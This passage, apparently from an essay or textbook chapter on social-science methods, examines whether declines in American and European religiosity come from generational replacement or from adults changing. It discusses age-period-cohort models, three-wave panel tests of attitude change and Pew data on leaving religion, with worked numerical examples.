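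They also fitted six such models to the General Social Survey for 1974 to 2014. The models that treated cohort as random showed little difference in happiness between older and younger cohorts, while the others showed that younger cohorts were less happy. For political views, in one model Americans of all ages became much more conservative over the forty years, with little change as people aged. In another, people became more conservative as they aged, and the baby boomers were more liberal than the cohorts on either side.

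The usual version of the model treats both period and cohort as random and tends to flatten the cohort slope, which is a serious problem for research on generations. Fosse and Winship think this happens because cohort has the most categories, so the same slope produces more variance across cohorts than across periods, and the model shrinks the cohort slope more. A finding of "no cohort trend" from such a model is therefore very weak evidence that there is no trend.

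Research on religion has also produced conflicting results. According to Voas and Chaves, the sociologist Philip Schwadel reported in 2010 that American churchgoing showed no substantial cohort differences. A year later, using a different method, he attributed most of a moderate decline to differences between cohorts. American churchgoing can't have changed that much in a year, so the change of method probably explains the different results.

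### Bounds instead of a single answer

Fosse and Winship recommend reporting a range instead of a single answer. If we assume that, in the imaginary country, ageing does not make people less religious and later cohorts are not more religious than earlier ones, the age slope must lie between 0 and +0.50, the period slope between −0.60 and −0.10, and the cohort slope between −0.50 and 0. The generational and ageing readings are the two ends of this range.

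A stronger assumption narrows the range of possible cohort slopes. If we have reason to think that ageing adds at most 0.10 points a year, or six points over sixty years, the cohort slope must lie between −0.50 and −0.40. Cohort differences then explain most of the decline. This result still depends heavily on the assumption, but readers can see and dispute it.

The bends in an age curve can also narrow the range of possible slopes. Suppose that, with its slope removed, the curve drops two points between ages 35 and 40. If we assume that religion never declines with age, the slope must add at least two points over those five years to cancel the drop.

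Fosse and Winship tested their method on scores from a ten-word vocabulary quiz, using 23,824 American-born white men aged 30 and over from the General Social Survey. They found that the cohort slope was 0.506 higher than the age slope, in the units of their model, so it must be at least 0.506 if vocabulary does not shrink with age. They estimated that the part of the cohort trend that operated through rising education was 0.888, and took this as an upper limit because later cohorts read less, which should have held their vocabulary back. From these limits they concluded that cohort effects dominate. The upper limit is less secure because the claim about reading is contestable, while the lower limit needs only a mild assumption about ageing.

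Researchers outside American sociology now use bounds too. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) applies them to three national surveys. Older methods persist in health research, where *Trends in the prevalence of anorexia nervosa among individuals under 45 years* still describes the intrinsic estimator and hierarchical models as ways to handle the problem.

### Defining cohort effects differently

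Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, think the conventional model is designed to answer the wrong question. Ryder had argued that social change produces different cohorts when it affects people of different ages differently, so Luo and Hodges define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period. An event that lowers churchgoing only among the young creates a cohort effect, whereas one that lowers everyone's churchgoing by five points does not.

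The definition makes the model estimable and allows cohort differences to grow or fade as people age. It also fits Barton, where only the newcomers differed. But the model would miss a long, steady generational decline. In the imaginary country, every age group falls by 0.60 points a year, so age and period do not interact, and the model would show no cohort effect even if the generational reading were true. The model is therefore poorly suited to explaining a trend, though it works well for finding cohorts that depart from one.

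Luo and Hodges also question whether a curved cohort effect is purely about cohorts. Birth year is survey year minus age, so its square expands into a squared period term, a squared age term and an age-by-period interaction. The data can still determine the coefficient on squared birth year, but interpreting it as a separate cohort effect assumes that cohorts have an effect beyond those of age and period.

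### The case for the generational reading

Some combinations of age, period and cohort trends fit the data but are hard to believe. In *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, Gelman imagines that Americans move one point a year towards the Democrats, that each person moves one point a year towards the Republicans as they age, and that each cohort is one point more Republican than the last. The three trends cancel out, so no survey would show them. He doubts that they make much political sense.

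Voas and Chaves reason in the same way about religion. They accept that other combinations of effects could produce their graphs, but argue that these are implausible. Their main example is religious affiliation in Britain, where the cohort lines stayed nearly flat from 1983 to 2013. Flat lines mean $a + p$ is about zero, so either ageing and period each had little effect, or their effects cancelled out. Voas and Chaves think the effects are unlikely to cancel for thirty years, and even less likely to do so in one country after another.

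The sizes of the effects involved support the view that generations really differ. If they did not, ageing would have to raise British affiliation by 0.7 points a year, the amount attributed to cohort replacement, or more than 40 points over sixty years of adult life, while period effects lowered it by the same amount. Small effects are harder to rule out. If ageing added 0.05 points a year and period effects removed 0.07, a cohort would lose 0.6 points in thirty years, too little for a survey to detect. But effects that small would hardly change the cohort slope.

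The repetition across countries is weaker evidence than it looks. Western countries have similar cultures and life courses, so a balance between age and period effects that arose in one might well arise in others. The cohort lines also aren't flat everywhere. In New Zealand, change within cohorts accounts for nearly half of the decline in affiliation. The ageing reading requires only that the period effect there be stronger than the age effect, not that the two balance exactly.

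Voas and Chaves also point out that the gaps between British cohorts are uneven, with the largest drops among people born after the Second World War. If age and period explained all the differences between cohorts, the cohort lines would be evenly spaced. If the gaps between successive decades of birth were 2, 8 and 5 points, for example, and ageing explained 5 points of each, the true cohort effects would be +3, −3 and 0. One generation would then be naturally more religious than its parents' and the next less so. A decline that varies in speed seems much more likely, though such a reversal is possible. Because uneven gaps are a kind of bend, the data do establish the starting point of this argument.

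Voas and Chaves's argument about life events also relies on bends in the cohort lines. If age affected religion, we would expect it to do so through events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement, which would leave bumps. They see none in British affiliation. This is good evidence against large, sudden effects at particular ages, but weaker evidence against gradual ones, because people marry and have children at widely different ages, and averaging would smooth out the bumps.

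They add that the generational reading has a simple mechanism, since people raised in less religious homes become less religious adults. The ageing reading, they say, would require everyone to struggle constantly between growing devotion and times hostile to religion. That overstates the difficulty, because a cohort's average can stay the same while some members become more religious and others less.

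### An objection about age and curves

Schnabel and Bock disagree with Voas and Chaves about whether intense American religion is declining. In *The Continuing Persistence of Intense Religion in the United States* (2018), they object that Voas and Chaves have not justified assuming that age has no effect. Marriage, children, illness or the approach of death might make moderately religious people more intensely religious, or push them away from religion. If equal numbers moved in each direction, a cohort graph would show no bump.

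Their other objection is that a straight trend line can make a temporary rise look like a lasting decline. Suppose 40 percent of people are strongly religious every year from 1974 to 2014, except from 1980 to 1988, when the figure is 50 percent. A straight line fitted to these numbers falls by about six points over forty years, even though the series ends where it began. Schnabel and Bock found a similar bump in several measures during the Reagan years. When they allowed for it, first with a separate term for 1980 to 1988 and then with trend lines that could bend, the decline in strong affiliation was no longer statistically significant.

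They are right about straight lines, but a temporary rise across all cohorts barely changes the gaps between cohorts that the generational reading relies on. Their point about age is harder to answer. They plotted strong affiliation by age group and found that older groups were more attached and that each group's level was fairly steady outside the Reagan years. Age alone could produce this pattern without having to cancel out a period effect, so the argument that such a balance is improbable does not apply.

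If age were the whole explanation, though, strong affiliation should rise steadily within each cohort as its members grow older. Voas and Chaves found that since 1988 the rise within cohorts has offset only about a fifth of the effect of cohort replacement, which is too small a rise for ageing alone. A period decline could have hidden some of the rise due to ageing, but then the two effects would again have to offset each other.

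### Checking a published claim

1. Find the assumption that produced the answer. It may be a variable the researcher left out, two groups set equal, or a constraint inside the software.
2. Work out the rival reading. If the cohort slope were zero, how large would the age effect have to be over a lifetime, and is that believable?
3. Check whether the claim depends on a slope or a bend. A sudden break between cohorts is much safer evidence than a steady trend.
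4. See whether the result survives different groupings and codings. Give little weight to a flat cohort trend from a hierarchical model.
5. Look at the cohort graph, then see whether the trend remains without any unusual decade.
6. Look for outside evidence on how religion or party changes with age, preferably from a time or place with little overall change.

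## Following the same people to see whether adults change

When a cohort's average stays flat, researchers need a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, to count the members who moved in opposite directions. Even with a panel this is hard, because people often give different answers without having changed. A woman who reports weekly churchgoing in 2010 and none in 2012 may have left her church. But she may have been ill that year or misheard the question, and may be going every week again by 2014. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with two interviews, so they need at least three to learn whether adults change for good.

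### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two models of how people arrive at their answers. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, $U_i$, and every answer is that baseline plus a temporary influence, $v_{it}$:

$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

In the active updating model, people start from their last answer, and whatever has happened since then moves it:

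$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

The models differ in whether $v_{it}$ lasts. Under settled dispositions it is gone by the next interview, while under active updating it becomes part of the new starting point. "Updating" covers any lasting change, including losing a habit without thinking about it. Even someone with no real opinion who answers almost at random fits the settled model, because none of the changes in their answers last.

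Suppose a survey asks how many Sundays a month people go to church, and the woman answers four in 2010 and none in 2012. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, so the best guess for 2014 is their average, two. If she updates, the 2010 answer is out of date and the best guess is none. Her own answer in 2014 would prove little, but across thousands of people the models predict different patterns. Kiley and Vaisey combine them in one equation:

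$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\phi\, y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\, y_{i1}]$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and $\phi$ is the weight on the more recent of the two. If dispositions are settled, both answers count equally and $\phi$ is 0.5. If people update, $\phi$ rises towards 1. With $\phi = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the forecast for the woman would be 1.6 Sundays.

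If nobody has really changed their view on a yes-or-no question, about half of the people whose first two answers differ will repeat the newer answer at the third interview, and the rest will go back to the older one. A share above half is evidence of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey give the example of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those kept the new answer at the third, compared with 129 expected by chance. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed lasting change.

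That count looks too low. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 changes were noise, half of the 220 would also have kept their new answer, for a total of 147. The better estimate is therefore 37 people, or 1.6 percent in about two years, which is still very few.

### What the American panels found

Kiley and Vaisey ran the test on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which had three panels between 2006 and 2014. Each panel interviewed the same adults three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40 percent. Most values of $\phi$ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. By their count, lasting change involved less than 1 percent of people on most questions and never more than 5 percent, though these figures should roughly double if they have the same problem as the abortion example.

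Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest $\phi$ of all. It reached 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel but only 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within the Obama administration. People in the 2008–2012 panel did update their views, but they were also judging a different president, because the president changed between the first two interviews.

The age results partly support the impressionable years hypothesis. Of the 108 questions with some updating, 14 showed more of it among younger adults, eight showed more among older adults, and the other 86 showed no consistent difference by age. Evidence of updating disappeared after age 30 on whether most people can be trusted and on whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. The survey starts at age 18, so it would miss changes in attitudes that settled earlier.

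Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reached a stronger conclusion with a different method. They fitted several versions of each model to all three answers, instead of only predicting the last one, and compared the fits. The more than 500 questions mentioned in the abstract are the same 183 questions counted separately for each panel, which makes 536 sets of data. Models of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of these sets and models of active updating in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. The updating models fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

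This is a useful check on the method, but not an independent replication. Splitting the sample by panel also makes rare changes harder to detect. If the 2,259 people in the abortion example were divided equally among the three panels, each panel would contain only about a dozen who had changed permanently.

Even rare changes can move a total, as they did in Ashby. If all 37 lasting changes on the abortion question had gone the same way, opinion would have shifted by 0.8 points a year, slightly faster than replacement in Barton. Kiley and Vaisey argue that, on questions where most adults have settled views, society must change mainly through replacement. But that depends on whether the few who do change mostly cancel each other out, and $\phi$ doesn't measure the direction of their changes.

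### Religious practice and party

Religion and party are both exceptions to the general pattern. Kiley and Vaisey found a median $\phi$ above 0.6 in only two groups of questions, religious activity and public spending, and in the case of spending, policy itself was changing. When Vaisey and Kiley analysed the panels separately, half of the data sets on religious behaviours such as churchgoing favoured updating, the highest share of any subject. Older adults updated more than younger ones on how often they took part in religious activities.

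Kiley and Vaisey suggest that churchgoing lasts because it brings friends. Someone who starts going meets people who expect to see him the following week, which helps him keep going. The same reasoning should apply to leaving, since someone who stops going loses that company. It also fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that there was less updating in how often people see friends or relatives in general than in churchgoing.

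Party identification showed more updating than any other political question, and at all ages. It was also among the most consistent answers in the survey, so most people kept their party and those who switched tended to stay with the new one. Kiley and Vaisey offer an explanation similar to the one for churchgoing, that switching party involves changing a public registration. It is less convincing here, because people can identify with a different party without changing their registration.

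They also think ideology comes first and people adjust their party to match it, because after age 30 people changed their party but hardly changed their ideology. A liberal Republican, for example, would become a liberal Democrat rather than a conservative Republican.

The evidence of updating was less consistent in the separate panels. For both churchgoing and party identification, the evidence favoured updating in at least one panel but not in all three. Vaisey and Kiley think lasting change in these two measures may occur, but too rarely to detect reliably in samples of this size.

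### Longer panels and slow change

Four years is a short time for detecting change in an adult. Suppose a man's support for some policy drifts by 0.05 points a year on a five-point scale, while his answers vary by half a point from one interview to the next for no lasting reason. After four years he has moved only 0.2 points, which the noise easily hides, but after twenty years he has moved a full point.

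In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six long-running panels from five countries and 428 measures of things such as attitudes and values. His model gives each person a starting level and a straight line of change, rather than assuming that people either stay at a baseline or move on from their last answer. It allows early experiences to have delayed effects, so a childhood event can influence someone's views on family life only once they have children. He concluded that people change persistently as they move through life, but by much less than they differ from one another at the start.

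Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that Lersch's model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures and the settled dispositions model for 112. They put the average change Lersch found at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. For a habit that 60 percent of people have, that would be a little over three percentage points, about half the change that cohort replacement would produce in Barton over the same period.

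Much of the disagreement between Lersch and the General Social Survey studies is therefore about emphasis. When they pooled the data, both sides found small but lasting change on most questions. Edelmann and colleagues think the argument went wrong because researchers kept asking whether people change instead of how much. They fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven surveys and divided the variation in answers into stable differences between people, lasting change within people, and a remainder of noise and temporary change. The table gives their results for some of the American questions.

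| Question | Stable differences, % | Lasting change, % | Remainder, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending religious services | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| Party identification | 88 | 6 | 5 |
| Liberal or conservative | 75 | 7 | 18 |
| Same-sex marriage | 82 | 4 | 14 |
| Legalizing marijuana | 78 | 3 | 20 |

When the remainder is excluded, lasting change accounted for a median of 9 percent of the variation across all 609 questions, and no more than 26 percent for any question. Questions about religious identification had some of the lowest percentages, so people may change how often they practise a religion more readily than what they call themselves.

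The table also weakens the claim that people fit their party to their ideology, because lasting change is about as large for party as for ideology. Random errors in people's answers may explain why Kiley and Vaisey found a contrast between the two, since such errors push $\phi$ towards 0.5 and the remainder is much larger for ideology than for party. This is only a possible explanation, because they found very little correlation between $\phi$ and the reliability of questions overall.

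Short panels miss some slow change. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, the share of variation due to lasting change fell for nearly all of the 249 questions they could test this way. But that share was still modest in panels that ran for decades. The straight-line model also handles reversed changes badly, which is a particular problem for religion. Someone who leaves a church at 25 and returns at 40 has made two lasting changes, but the model would count much of this as noise.

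Lersch attributes lasting change to new roles and surroundings, but according to Edelmann and colleagues he did not measure these directly. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tested six events that change people's roles: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. Using four long panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, he compared how views changed among people who went through each event and among people who had not. None of the events had a substantive effect on his 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences, whatever people's age or interest in politics. He did not examine party sympathy, voting or churchgoing, so marriage or parenthood could still affect these.

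### Same-sex marriage

American opinion on same-sex marriage is a clear case of adults changing their minds. Support rose from roughly a third of adults in 2006 to more than half in 2014, a gain of at least 17 points. By the speed test, replacement could have added no more than about 14 points in those eight years, even if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died had opposed it. If support was a more realistic 40 or 50 points higher among new adults than among those who died, replacement would have added five to seven points, so most of the rise must have come from people who were already adults.

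In the panel data, Kiley and Vaisey also found evidence of updating on all six questions about gay rights. The questions on marriage and on civil liberties for gay people had the highest values of $\phi$ in their categories.

Yet in the table, lasting change accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in answers about same-sex marriage. An invented panel shows how both results can be true. Of 100 people, 50 support same-sex marriage throughout, 44 oppose it throughout and six switch from opposing to supporting it over four years. Support rises by six points, twice as fast as replacement in Barton, entirely because adults change their minds. But the switches account for only about 4 percent of the variation, because the other 94 people still disagree with each other as much as before.

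Edelmann and colleagues infer from the small amount of lasting change in adults that cohort replacement is the more likely cause of most cultural trends. This doesn't follow, because a source of change can explain very little of why people differ and still explain all of a trend. They do recognise that a two-point shift in support for gay marriage can have large consequences.

Support for legalizing marijuana also rose considerably. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on it and concluded that replacement had driven most of the change. That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because if every adult became slightly more favourable to legalization, the equation would absorb the shift into $\alpha$ and leave $\phi$ unchanged. When they later analysed the panels separately, the data from at least one supported updating on marijuana.

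Kiley and Vaisey attribute the gay rights results to the attention the issue received and to a shift among political leaders. President Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage during these years, and some Republican leaders followed. Few issues can get that much public attention at once, so Kiley and Vaisey don't expect many opinions to change this way.

Opinions about marriage probably differ from religion and party in two other ways. They are easier to change than membership of a congregation, because no weekly routine or circle of friends depends on them. The changes also went mostly in one direction, so they added up. People both join and leave churches, and switch parties in both directions, so a lot of lasting change in religion and party can cancel out in the total.

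### Dropout, answer error and habit

People drop out of panel surveys, and those who changed may be more likely to do so. Suppose 1,000 churchgoers join a panel and 100 of them stop going to church. If 40 percent of those who quit church drop out of the survey, but only 20 percent of the others do, the last round of interviews will include 60 people who quit and 720 who still attend. The share who quit will appear to be 7.7 percent instead of 10. This could easily happen when people move to a new town, because they may stop attending their old church and the interviewer may not have their new address.

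Both General Social Survey studies use weights to correct for dropout. Weights work well if the people who leave the panel are otherwise like those who stay and have the same recorded characteristics, such as age. They can't correct for dropout that is linked to the change being measured. Vaisey and Kiley accept that they might therefore have underestimated lasting change, but see no reason to think people who update are more likely to drop out.

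Answer error causes the opposite problem in a simple count of changes, because it makes far too many people seem to have changed. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question three times, 5 percent of the answers are wrong each time, and 20 people change their minds for good between the first two interviews. About 111 people will appear to have changed between those interviews, and about 57 percent of them will give the new answer again in the third. The actual results for the abortion question were almost the same, with 11 percent appearing to change and 57 percent of those keeping the new answer. A small rate of error is enough to produce most of the apparent change.

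The three-wave test handles error better than a simple count, but it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a real change of mind that lasted a month. In his dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley (2021) looked more closely at this short-term movement, using 544 questions from ten panels. He found that attitudes that are stable on average over the long term often vary a great deal in the short term, although some people hold steady on any given issue. Combining several questions on the same topic reduces the error. When Kiley and Vaisey did this for abortion and other topics, the answers became more consistent but the estimated amount of updating did not change, which suggests that the test does separate lasting change from noise.

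People may also repeat an old answer out of habit, or to seem consistent. A man who has called himself a Catholic in two interviews may do so again in the third, even if he no longer thinks of himself as one. Real change would then look like a settled disposition. Kiley and Vaisey argue that people's answers vary too much for this to explain their results in general. Their argument is good for questions about racial stereotypes, which people answered very erratically, but weaker for churchgoing and party, which have some of the steadiest answers in the survey. Habit can't fully explain the results even for those two, because both also showed lasting change.

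Being interviewed can also change people. Someone who has never thought about an issue may form an opinion after the first interview and keep it, which would appear as updating. Kiley and Vaisey count this as genuine change, but it would tell us little about people who never took part in a survey. Researchers often check for the effects of both repeated questioning and dropout by interviewing a fresh sample alongside the panel. If newcomers of the same age and background answer differently from people on their third interview, either repeated questioning or dropout has affected the results.

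## Dating the departure: upbringing, adolescence or adulthood

Young adults may be less religious than their elders because fewer grew up with a religion, because more left one before age 18, when adult surveys begin, or because more left soon after. Questions about upbringing and age at leaving can show how much each contributed.

### Fewer religious childhoods

Religious childhoods have become less common in the United States. Voas and Chaves report that 98 percent of General Social Survey respondents born before 1925 said they grew up in a religion, compared with 87 percent of those born since 1985. The share who remembered going to services nearly every week at age 11 or 12 also fell, from 72 percent of respondents born before 1935 to 58 percent of those born since 1965.

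Their parents' attendance fell by less. Among people born before 1935, 61 percent said their mothers had gone nearly every week and 48 percent said their fathers had. For those born since 1965, the figures were 56 and 41 percent. Children's attendance exceeded their mothers' by 11 points in the older group but by only two points in the younger. Parents probably became less likely to send their children to services that they did not attend themselves. The survey asked these questions in only three years, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

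Upbringing can't explain the whole rise in "nones", people who tell surveys they have no religion. Hout and Fischer (2001), in *Explaining the Rise of Americans With No Religious Preference*, found that nones doubled from 7 to 14 percent of American adults during the 1990s. The share who had grown up without a religion rose by only four points, from 2.5 to 6.5 percent, over a longer period, from the early 1970s to the late 1990s. Even if everyone raised without a religion had stayed without one, that rise would account for little more than half of the increase in nones. Among people raised Protestant, the share with no religion rose from 5 percent in the 1970s to 11 percent in 1998–2000.

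### Upbringing and outcome in two age groups

To measure the two causes, we need to compare people's religious upbringing with their present religion in an older and a younger cohort. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 36,908 adults about both in 2023 and 2024. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 percent of people aged 65 and over who grew up with a religion now have none, compared with 35 percent of those under 30. Among people who grew up without a religion, 46 percent of the older group now have one, compared with 20 percent of the younger group.

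We also need the share of each group that grew up with a religion. Pew Research Center's *Religious upbringing and childhood education* (2025) puts it at 94 percent for people born before 1950, 81 percent for those born in the 1990s and 75 percent for those born from 2000 to 2006. These birth years don't match the age groups exactly, so the table uses 94 percent for the older group and 78 percent, a rough midpoint, for the younger one. The table also leaves out the few people who did not answer.

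| Upbringing | Religion now | Aged 65 and over, per 100 | Under 30, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Has one | 82 | 51 |
| Religious | None | 12 | 27 |
| No religion | Has one | 3 | 4 |
| No religion | None | 3 | 18 |
| **All nones** | | **15** | **45** |

The Diocese of Scranton cites a Pew finding that a quarter of adults aged 18 to 24 were raised in a religion but are now nones, which is close to the table's 27 in 100.

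Before rounding, the gap in the share of nones between the two age groups is 29.4 percentage points. Kitagawa's method can split this gap if we compare two cohorts instead of two dates. Each part is the difference in one factor between the cohorts, multiplied by the other factor's average across the two cohorts.

| Source of the gap | Difference between the groups | Multiplied by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
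| More grew up without a religion | 16 points | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| More left the religion they grew up in | 22 points | 0.86 | 18.9 |
| Fewer took up a religion after growing up without one | 26 points | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| Total | | | 29.4 |

The 0.43 in the first row is the average amount that a non-religious upbringing adds to the chance of being a none. The increase is 0.41 in the older group (54 percent minus 13) and 0.45 in the younger (80 percent minus 35). The other two multipliers are the shares of people who grew up with and without a religion, averaged across the two groups.

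Leaving therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and upbringing for about a quarter. If the true share of under-30s with a religious upbringing were 75 or 81 percent instead of 78, leaving would still account for 60 to 70 percent of the gap. The estimate for leaving may be too low, because people under 30 have had much less time to leave than older people.

### Age at leaving

In a separate survey of 8,937 adults in May 2025, Pew asked when these changes happened. Alper and colleagues report that 53 percent of the nones who had grown up with a religion said they left it before turning 18, and another 36 percent said they left before 30. People who changed from one religion to another tended to do so later, and only about three in ten did so before 18.

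We can use these ages to divide the 18.9 points that came from leaving. Everyone under 30 who has left did so before 30, so about 60 percent of them (53 out of 89) would have left before 18. If the older group followed the overall pattern, about 12 of the 18.9 points came from departures before 18 and about 7 from later ones. The 12 would be higher if older people had left later than average, which is plausible because they have had more years to leave.

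On these estimates, about 19 of the 29 points already existed by age 18, 7 from upbringing and 12 from early leaving.

The ages people give for leaving a religion are imprecise, because leaving can be gradual. Among nones who had left a religion, 42 percent said gradually drifting away was an extremely or very important reason. Someone who stopped praying at 13, went to church with her parents until 17 and still ticked "Catholic" on forms at 22 could reasonably give any of those ages as the age she left. Voas and Chaves omit 18- and 19-year-olds from their analysis partly because religious identity and practice often haven't settled until the early twenties.

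Attendance may also drop after people reach adulthood. Baptist Standard's *Decline of religion remains stalled but no revival yet* reports Pew's finding that 41 percent of Americans born between 2003 and 2007 attend services at least monthly, compared with 26 percent of those born between 1995 and 2002. Pew's researchers caution that the youngest adults have matched or exceeded slightly older ones before, and that a gap then tends to appear. Perhaps many 18-year-olds still go to church because they live with their parents.

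### Growing up without a religion and staying without one

The smallest part of the gap, 3.6 points, arises because Americans raised without a religion have become less likely to adopt one later. Hout and Fischer report that 72 percent of such people born before 1945 had a religion when interviewed, compared with half of those born from 1945 to 1959 and a third of those born from 1960 to 1974.

Marriage explains part of the change. People raised without a religion often used to adopt one when they married, nearly always their spouse's. By the late 1990s they were marrying later, if at all, and were more likely to marry someone who had no religion either. Among married people raised without a religion, the share whose spouse had none rose from 16 to 32 percent between the early 1970s and the early 1990s.

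Age could also explain some of the difference, since older people have had longer to find a religion. But Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) found in *Religious switching* that the share of people with a non-religious upbringing who remained nones rose from 53 percent in 2014 to 73 percent in 2023–24, and rose in every age group. Few people seem to take up a religion late, either. About 39 percent of people born in the 1960s and raised without a religion had left the nones by 2023–24, not much more than the third that Hout and Fischer found for a similar cohort more than twenty years earlier.

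### How small losses compound

If 90 percent of children in each generation keep their family's religion and nobody comes back, only 59 percent of the original families' descendants will still have it after five generations.

The losses can also grow because people who stay may practise less. Alper and colleagues grouped people raised in a religion by how religious their childhood home was, using questions about churchgoing, family conversations and activities such as bedtime prayers. Of those from highly religious homes, 82 percent still identified with their childhood religion, compared with 62 percent from medium-low homes and 47 percent from the least religious homes. If the children of a highly religious couple keep the religion at the 82 percent rate but raise their own children in medium-low homes, about 51 percent of the grandchildren would keep it (0.82 × 0.62), compared with 67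 percent if the homes had stayed highly religious.

To project the share of nones, we can treat the proportions who leave and who stay without a religion as fixed rates. If $n_t$ is the share of one generation with no religion, and every child starts with the parents' religion or lack of one, the next generation's share is

$$n_{t+1} = s\,n_t + l\,(1-n_t)$$

where $s$ is the proportion of people with a non-religious upbringing who stay nones, and $l$ is the proportion of people with a religious upbringing who become nones. Among Americans under 30, $s$ is 0.80 and $l$ is 0.35. Starting from the 22 percent who grew up without a religion, the share of nones goes to 45 percent, then 55, then 60, and eventually levels off at $l/(l+1-s)$, or 64 percent. More than half of the total increase comes in the first generation, because as nones become more common, fewer people have a religion to leave.

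Hout and Fischer did a more detailed version of this calculation, with six religious categories, using surveys from 1998 to 2000. They found that nones would level off at 24 percent and concluded that the most dramatic consequences of the recent changes were already visible. In Pew's 2023–24 study, nones were 29 percent of adults. The mathematics was sound, but more people began to leave religion and fewer people raised without a religion adopted one. The 64 percent figure could be too high or too low for the same reason. It also assumes that religious and non-religious people have equal numbers of children.

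### Weaker transmission without rebellion

Parents can raise their children exactly as they were raised themselves and still pass on less of their religion, even if no child quarrels with them about it. Imagine a town where 80 percent of adults go to church. Children whose parents don't go never start, while churchgoers' children have a 50 percent chance of going as adults, plus 0.4 points for every percentage point of churchgoers in the town. In the first generation, 82 percent of churchgoers' children go as adults, and churchgoing in the town falls to 66 percent. The next generation has fewer churchgoing friends and neighbours, so only 76 percent of churchgoers' children go as adults, and churchgoing falls to 50 percent. In the generation after that, 70 percent do, and churchgoing falls to 35 percent.

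*Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity* tests this kind of process with a microsimulation, a computer model of many individual people. "Fuzzy fidelity" refers to the moderately religious part of a population. The paper compares the model's results with changes in religiosity over nine waves of the European Social Survey. The best explanation for secularization was a cohort effect in which the social environment weakened the transmission of religion. It fitted both the overall decline in religiosity and the changing shares of religious, fuzzy and secular people.

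The simulation is good evidence that weaker transmission could produce Europe's decline. It is weaker evidence that this happened, because the researchers built the model on an existing theory of secularization and the survey's waves span less than twenty years, so much of the case for a cohort effect rests on the theory. Still, matching the shares of all three groups is a harder test than matching a single average, since a wrong model could more easily match the average by luck.

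American surveys also suggest that the same religious upbringing has less effect than it used to. Among people who went to services at least monthly as children, 53 percent of those born before 1950 still go monthly, according to the Pew Research Center. The figure is 35 percent for those born in the 1980s, 33 percent for the 1990s and 35 percent for 2000 to 2006. If people usually returned to church in their thirties, we would expect those born in the 1980s to attend more than the youngest adults, but the two groups attend at the same rate.

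In his Duke University dissertation, *Cohort Succession, Intergenerational Transmission, and the Decline of Religion*, Brauer (2019) studied religious decline using answers from several generations of the same families, so he did not have to rely on children's memories of how religious their parents were. Individual and family characteristics explained the fall in attendance between generations, but little of the fall in how religious people considered themselves.

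The unexplained part fits the idea that the surrounding culture weakened transmission, but it would also include any family influence the surveys didn't measure. Even so, the difference between the two results suggests that parents have less control over whether a child feels religious than over whether the child goes to church.

Of the American nones who left a childhood religion, 44 percent said an important reason for leaving was that it wasn't important in their life, and 42 percent cited gradual drift. But 51 percent said they had stopped believing its teachings, 38 percent were unhappy with its teachings on social and political issues, and 34 percent cited scandals. People could choose several reasons, so many may have both drifted away and objected.

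### Errors in recalled upbringing

All calculations based on upbringing depend on what adults remember, and their present beliefs can affect those memories. Among Americans raised in a religion, 69 percent of those who remember the experience as mostly negative are now nones, compared with 10 percent of those who remember it as mostly positive. Bad experiences may drive people away, but Alper and colleagues note that people who leave may also look back more negatively.

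The same bias could affect whether people say they had a religion at all. Suppose 4 of the 18 young nones in the table who report a non-religious upbringing actually went to church until they were ten. Correcting their answers would reduce the part of the gap due to upbringing from 6.9 points to 4.7 and increase the part due to leaving from 18.9 to 22.1.

The opposite error is also possible. A man whose family called itself Catholic but never went to Mass may say he grew up Catholic, and will count as having left a religion he barely had. Voas and Chaves describe a shift from a culture in which quite unreligious people kept a religious identity to one in which they dropped it. A family that rarely went to church might therefore have called itself Protestant in the 1930s but said it had no religion in the 1990s. Some of the fall in religious upbringing may be a change in what families called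 themselves.

Religious and non-religious upbringings overlap. The Pew Research Center found that 17 percent of people who said they grew up without a religion went to services at least monthly as children, and 15 percent said religion was very important to their family. The youngest adults were also at least as likely as the oldest to say that religion had been very important to their family, although far fewer of them grew up with a religion. Perhaps people judge "very important" against the families around them.

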